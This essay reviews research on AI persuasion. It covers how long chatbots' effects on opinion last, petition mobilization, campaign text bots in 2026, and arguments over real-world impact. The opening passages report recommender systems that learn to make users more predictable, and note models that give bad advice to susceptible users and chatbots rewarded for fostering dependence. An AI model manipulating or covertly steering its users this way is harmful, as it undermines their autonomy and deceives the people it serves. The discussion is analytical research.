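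Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. Training may produce the second behavior if it raises the score, even if nobody intends it.

Whether training finds it depends partly on how far into the future the score covers. In a hypothetical example, a user clicks on three gardening videos a day whenever the system recommends them. If the system recommends political videos instead, the user clicks on two the first day, and the daily number rises by 0.1 each day until it levels off at five.

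| Period | Clicks from gardening | Clicks from politics |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 3 | 2 |
| First 21 days | 63 | 63 |
| First 60 days | 180 | about 254 |

A recommender system scored on today's clicks would recommend gardening indefinitely. If it were scored on two months of clicks, it would do better by turning the user into someone who watches politics, even though it would get fewer clicks for the first few days.

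Krueger and colleagues showed that a change in training can bring out this behaviour even when the scoring stays the same. They had programs predict two random numbers that averaged zero. The best immediate guess for both was zero, but a bad guess above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict later. Programs trained in the ordinary way guessed zero. The researchers then added a step that regularly replaced the worst fifth of the programs with copies of the best. Because the later benefit affected which programs were copied, the programs often learned to make the bad guess.

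In a toy news recommender, the same outer process made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers programmed these simulated users to change in response to recommendations, so the experiment shows that training can exploit changeable users, but it doesn't measure how changeable real people are. As a remedy, the researchers regularly moved each program to a different set of users so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

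*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences responded to what they saw. A recommender rewarded for long-term engagement pushed nearly all users' preferences towards the same point. Considering only the next choice reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way. A recommender could avoid most of the effect if its training penalized large departures from the drift seen under random recommendations.

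They acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had measured how much of this happens in practice. The experiment on X is some of the best evidence from real users, because it found that a ranked feed changes which accounts people choose to follow. But it doesn't show that the algorithm promoted those accounts because the change would increase engagement later. A system optimized only for the next click could have had the same effect by accident.

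A platform could test for the incentive by randomly giving some users a recommender trained on long-term engagement and others one trained on immediate clicks, then showing everyone the same neutral feed and comparing the two groups' choices. It would also have to track who left. Krueger and colleagues note that inflammatory content may drive moderate users away, which would make the remaining audience look more extreme even if nobody had changed.

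Chatbots could have the same incentive with fewer limits. The models that learned to give bad advice to susceptible users identified people who were already easy to please. A chatbot trained on whether customers renew their subscriptions over several years could also be rewarded for making them more dependent on it.

### Two explanations for the small effects on attitudes

Perhaps personal data give little power over opinions. Platforms had years of behavioural records, enormous numbers of users and a strong commercial reason to use both well. They held people's attention, but removing the ranked feed left attitudes about the same. Mercier's theory predicts something like this, because knowing what someone clicks on doesn't make them trust a stranger's post. On this view, an assistant with years of data on its user would keep them talking longer than a new chatbot would, but would be little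 better at persuading them.

The other explanation is that feeds were trained to get reactions, not to change beliefs. Any effect on opinions is a by-product, and the effects of posts that push in opposite directions may cancel out. A feed can also only choose from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write an answer to someone's objection. On this view, a chatbot trained to change beliefs could use personal data in a way that feeds never did.

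Both explanations allow AI to become very persuasive, and they make different predictions in only one of these cases:

| Type of assistant | If personal data have little power | If feeds merely had the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to keep users talking | Longer use, small effects on opinion | Longer use, small effects on opinion |
| Trained to persuade, without personal data | More persuasive | More persuasive |
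| Trained to persuade, with years of personal data | Hardly any better than without the data | Much better than without the data |

There is fairly good evidence that what a system is optimized for changes how it influences people. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings in a week just by rearranging posts other people had written, based on a feature linked to those feelings. In the British experiments, a reward model that chose replies for their persuasiveness made some chatbots more persuasive.

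That reward model is also the closest thing to a test of the last row. The result favours the sceptics, because giving the model personal data added less than a point. But it had only a short profile of each person, while a platform has years of data on their behaviour. A better test would train two reward models on the same persuasive conversations and give only one of them the participants' full chat histories.

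The feed experiments can't replace that test, because they compared a personalized feed with a feed of the newest posts. A fairer comparison would be with the best single feed for everyone, just as tailored messages should be compared with the best single message. A platform could make this comparison by adding a third group whose feed ranked posts by their popularity among all users. If that group spent as much time on the platform and changed its opinions as much as the group with personalized feeds, knowing the individual would add little even to the time people spend there.

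## Whether the effects last and reach people outside experiments

Researchers usually measure persuasion minutes after a conversation ends. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had discussed British policy with an AI, a debater or a canvasser, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again. This was five to ten months after their conversations, and typically ten.

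AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. The researchers also gave people from the charity experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and found no sign that either AI or the canvassers still affected how much these people donated. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, though they analysed it in the same way.

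They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by carelessness or a wish to please the researchers. This partly answers Barnes's worry that people's immediate ratings might be insincere, but her other worry, that the effects might not last, was mostly justified.

AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but this doesn't show that AI's persuasion lasts longer. The margins of error run from about 3% to 26% for AI and from 0% to 26% for the humans. The researchers found no sign that AI's effect faded faster, though they had a reason to expect it would. AI's long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend to be short-lived.

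In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If effects kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The experiments used different models and issues, but together they suggest that a large part of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

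Some human conversations have had longer-lasting effects, such as the deep canvassing in Florida that reduced prejudice for at least three months. Monbiot (2026), in *Hear This*, attributes this to the listening, which he thinks lets people change their minds without losing face. But listening by text may not be enough. In 71% of the human conversations in the expert contests, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and the humans' average effect still disappeared.

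### What fading implies about years of contact

These results count against the idea that one brilliant conversation will change someone for good, at least with today's models. They say much less about an assistant that talks to its user for years, because the effect of many conversations depends on how they combine. Suppose an assistant argues for a road charge once a month for a year, and the first conversation moves its user by 10 points. Here are three invented possibilities:

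| How the conversations combine | Total shift just after the twelfth |
|---|---|
| Each one only restores what has faded since the last | 10 points |
| Each adds 10 points, and 40% of the total survives until the next | about 17 points |
| Each adds 10 points, of which 1.5 are permanent and the rest disappear within a month | 26.5 points |

In all three cases, much of the effect of a single conversation could fade. In the first, the assistant never shifts the person's views further than it did on the first day. In the third, the small part of each conversation's effect that is permanent adds up, and after a year it makes up most of the shift.

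An assistant probably uses its best arguments in the first conversation, so the twelfth is likely to add less than is assumed in the third row. Between conversations, people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, though the assistant could respond to what they had heard. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to one conversation or twelve on the same issue, then surveying everyone several months after the last conversation.

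Fading effects also matter less when a persuader can choose when to persuade. Someone may ask an assistant about the candidates the night before an election, when an effect has to last only until they vote the next day. The campaigns that Kalla and Broockman studied couldn't use this timing, because their methods stopped working as election day approached.

### Acting without a change of mind

A signature or donation remains after the opinion behind it has faded, so a persuader who wants a single action may not need to change someone's mind for long. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could prompt such actions in a study of 14,779 British adults. AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions,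 on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted with AI about a neutral topic.

People counted as having signed a petition only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it. AI raised the share who did so by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also raised donations to the organisation by about 8 pence per person. The effect was weaker in a test of effort, where people could click up to 100 times to generate more money for the organisation. AI added 2.3 clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

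The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with 15 combinations the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

The results for different instructions are more convincing. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 points). The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the facts strategy produced the fewest signatures:

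| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All the strategies combined, with the AI choosing among them | 23.7 points |
| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Starting with small commitments and building up | 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and changed behaviour mainly among those who did. This probably explains why its effects on opinion didn't match its effects on action. An opponent who moves from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale raises the average but still won't sign, while a supporter at 90 may sign when asked, without any change of opinion. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act **mobilization**.

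Most of the experiments on tailoring measured opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that comparisons between personalized and generic messages may not carry over to behaviour. The 0.43 points that personal data added in 2025 could therefore be a poor guide to what the same data would add to signatures or votes. For getting people to act, the most useful fact about a person is whether they already agree. An assistant would often have this information about its user, but a stranger could get it by asking one question.

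All of these actions required little of participants, and the researchers paid them to take part. The experiments don't show that AI could persuade someone to get vaccinated, change their diet or give up a weekend to campaign.

### Votes and the cost of winning one

People worry most about effects on voting, and the closest evidence comes from experiments Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 American election. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. About one person in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in the other two countries, changed how they said they would vote.

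Those models are now old, so current ones might do better. But David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told the news agency AFP that voting intentions are not the same as votes, and that only a third of the American effect remained after a month. A third would be little more than a point. The participants knew they were talking to AI, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary chatbot use, but they were paid to talk to it.

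A campaign has to find people who will talk for nothing. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic consultancy Vector Political sent more than 3 million text messages during the 2026 campaign and got more than 35,000 conversations between its AI and voters, or about one for every 86 texts. The cost of changing a vote depends heavily on that ratio:

*cost per changed vote = cost of a text ÷ (share of people who talk × share of those who switch)*

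With an invented price of 3 cents a text, Vector's figure of 1.2% of people talking, and the American switching rate of one in 25, the cost per person who switches is about $64. If half as many people talked, it would be about $129. If instead the conversations took place a month before the election and two-thirds of the effect faded, it would be about $190.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded. Traditional methods are estimated to cost $100. The AI estimate depends on assumptions about how many people will talk to a chatbot and how different they are from paid participants, and a modest error could wipe out AI's advantage. The $100 estimate also looks too low for a general election, where Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact changed almost no votes.

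People may be less willing to talk once they know the caller is a machine. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* describes Matthew Diemer, a congressional candidate in Ohio who tried AI phone calls in 2024. The software made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, and nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Both findings can be true, because a label can drive away people who haven't started listening without affecting those who read to the end. Most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, and a law requiring this might reduce the number of conversations more than it reduces how persuasive they are.

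### Tadepalli's argument from the missing evidence

Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in experiments, people would have noticed by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published two weeks after the American midterm elections, accepts that the best models beat the best available humans in studies. He asks whether this turns into persuasion in the real world, and answers that it does not. His evidence includes:

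- **Adverts:** campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts and admitted that these weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly.
- **Text messages:** one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot.
- **Polls:** successful AI messaging should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in important races.
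- **Foreign influence:** OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

He explains the gap by the conditions of the experiments. Participants have agreed to pay attention to long messages, and people willing to do that may not hold their views very strongly. Participants also trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser at the door first has to persuade people to listen.

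The advert spending is weak evidence against the persuasiveness of conversational AI, because people watching an AI-made advert can't raise an objection and get an answer. Coppock and colleagues found that adverts made by people had small effects, so there was little reason to expect cheaper production to change many votes. A party that outspends its opponents can also lose for other reasons, such as voters being unhappy with the government.

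The polls can't show whether AI persuades voters outside experiments either. If Vector's AI persuaded one in 25 of the people it talked to, it changed about 1,400 votes across all its campaigns, far too few for polls to detect. Vector also works for Democrats, who did better than their polls. Its conversations can't explain a four-point error, but the error isn't evidence that they failed to persuade people. Even if AI were as persuasive by text as in the laboratory, the national result would have looked the same.

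Tadepalli shows that campaigns and foreign governments have not yet reached many people with persuasive AI, but he doesn't show how it affects the people they do reach. His evidence therefore supports his subtitle, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen", better than it supports his claim that experimental results don't carry over.

### What campaign chatbots did in 2026

Campaigns' chatbots were also quite different from the AI that beat the debaters. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that the firm Convos advises campaigns and their bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. That may well be the best way to get replies, but it gives up AI's main advantage. In the expert contests, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write short messages at a human pace.

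Convos also restricts its bots to material that the campaign has supplied, such as speeches and press releases. This keeps them from inventing policies, but leaves them fewer facts to draw on. Vector told CBS News that it had trained its AI to deep canvass. In the British experiments of 2025, a prompt for deep canvassing was less persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Campaigns may have good reasons for these choices, since a bot that misleads voters can cause a scandal, but their results are weak evidence of how persuasive an unrestricted model would be.

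The vendors' engagement figures are hard to compare. Vector told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts, several times the rate Tadepalli quotes, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That means 0.5% to 2% of everyone it contacts exchange ten or more texts. The 1.2% who had conversations with its AI fall within that range, so Vector may be counting only longer exchanges as conversations. None of these figures measures persuasion, and the vendors have an interest in making them sound impressive.

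Many campaigns use bots to learn about voters as well as to persuade them. The bots record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. Campaigns can also receive full transcripts, so one that begins with only a phone number can end up with a voter's own reasons for opposing a policy. Those reasons would be more useful for tailoring messages than the traits used in most experiments, but campaigns would have them only for the small minority of voters who reply.

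A campaign would find it difficult to test whether these conversations change votes by comparing people it texted with people it didn't. At Vector's rate of conversation and the American rate of switching, about one in 2,100 people texted would change their vote. An experiment would need about 18 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. It would be far easier to wait until people reply, then randomly give half of them a bot that argues for the candidate and half a bot that only answers practical questions about voting. About 2,500 people in each group would be enough to detect a switching rate of one in 25, provided they answered a survey afterwards. Vector alone had 14 times as many conversations as each group would need.

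### Influence that nobody else can see

Covert operations are harder to judge from the outside. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations. The reports suggest that these conversations happen, but that doesn't mean they work. Public measures of success, such as views, shares and replies on social media, would miss these private exchanges, which may be visible only to the two parties and the companies that carry them.

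OpenAI's reports also miss some operations. They cover only those that used its own models and that it caught, and clumsy operations are probably easier to catch than skilful ones. An operator who runs an open model on its own computers doesn't appear in any AI company's records. The first report also dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. Tadepalli is right that the documented operations look feeble, but this is better evidence about fake accounts posting in public than about sustained private conversations.

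Tadepalli's argument doesn't cover the agent that Amodei fears either. He limits it to political and social media persuasion by direct communication, and most of his explanation is about how hard it is to get people to listen, whereas a personal assistant's users already listen to it. If such an assistant pushed its users slightly towards one view over several years, the result could look like an ordinary change in public opinion, and only its developer would have records of the conversations.

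Independent researchers could still look for such an influence. They could pay people to use one of two randomly assigned assistants for a year and survey their opinions before and after, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with the two feeds on X. This would show whether the assistants affected opinions differently, but it would not detect an influence in the same direction by both. Detecting that would require a third group that used no assistant, and fewer people may agree to this each year.
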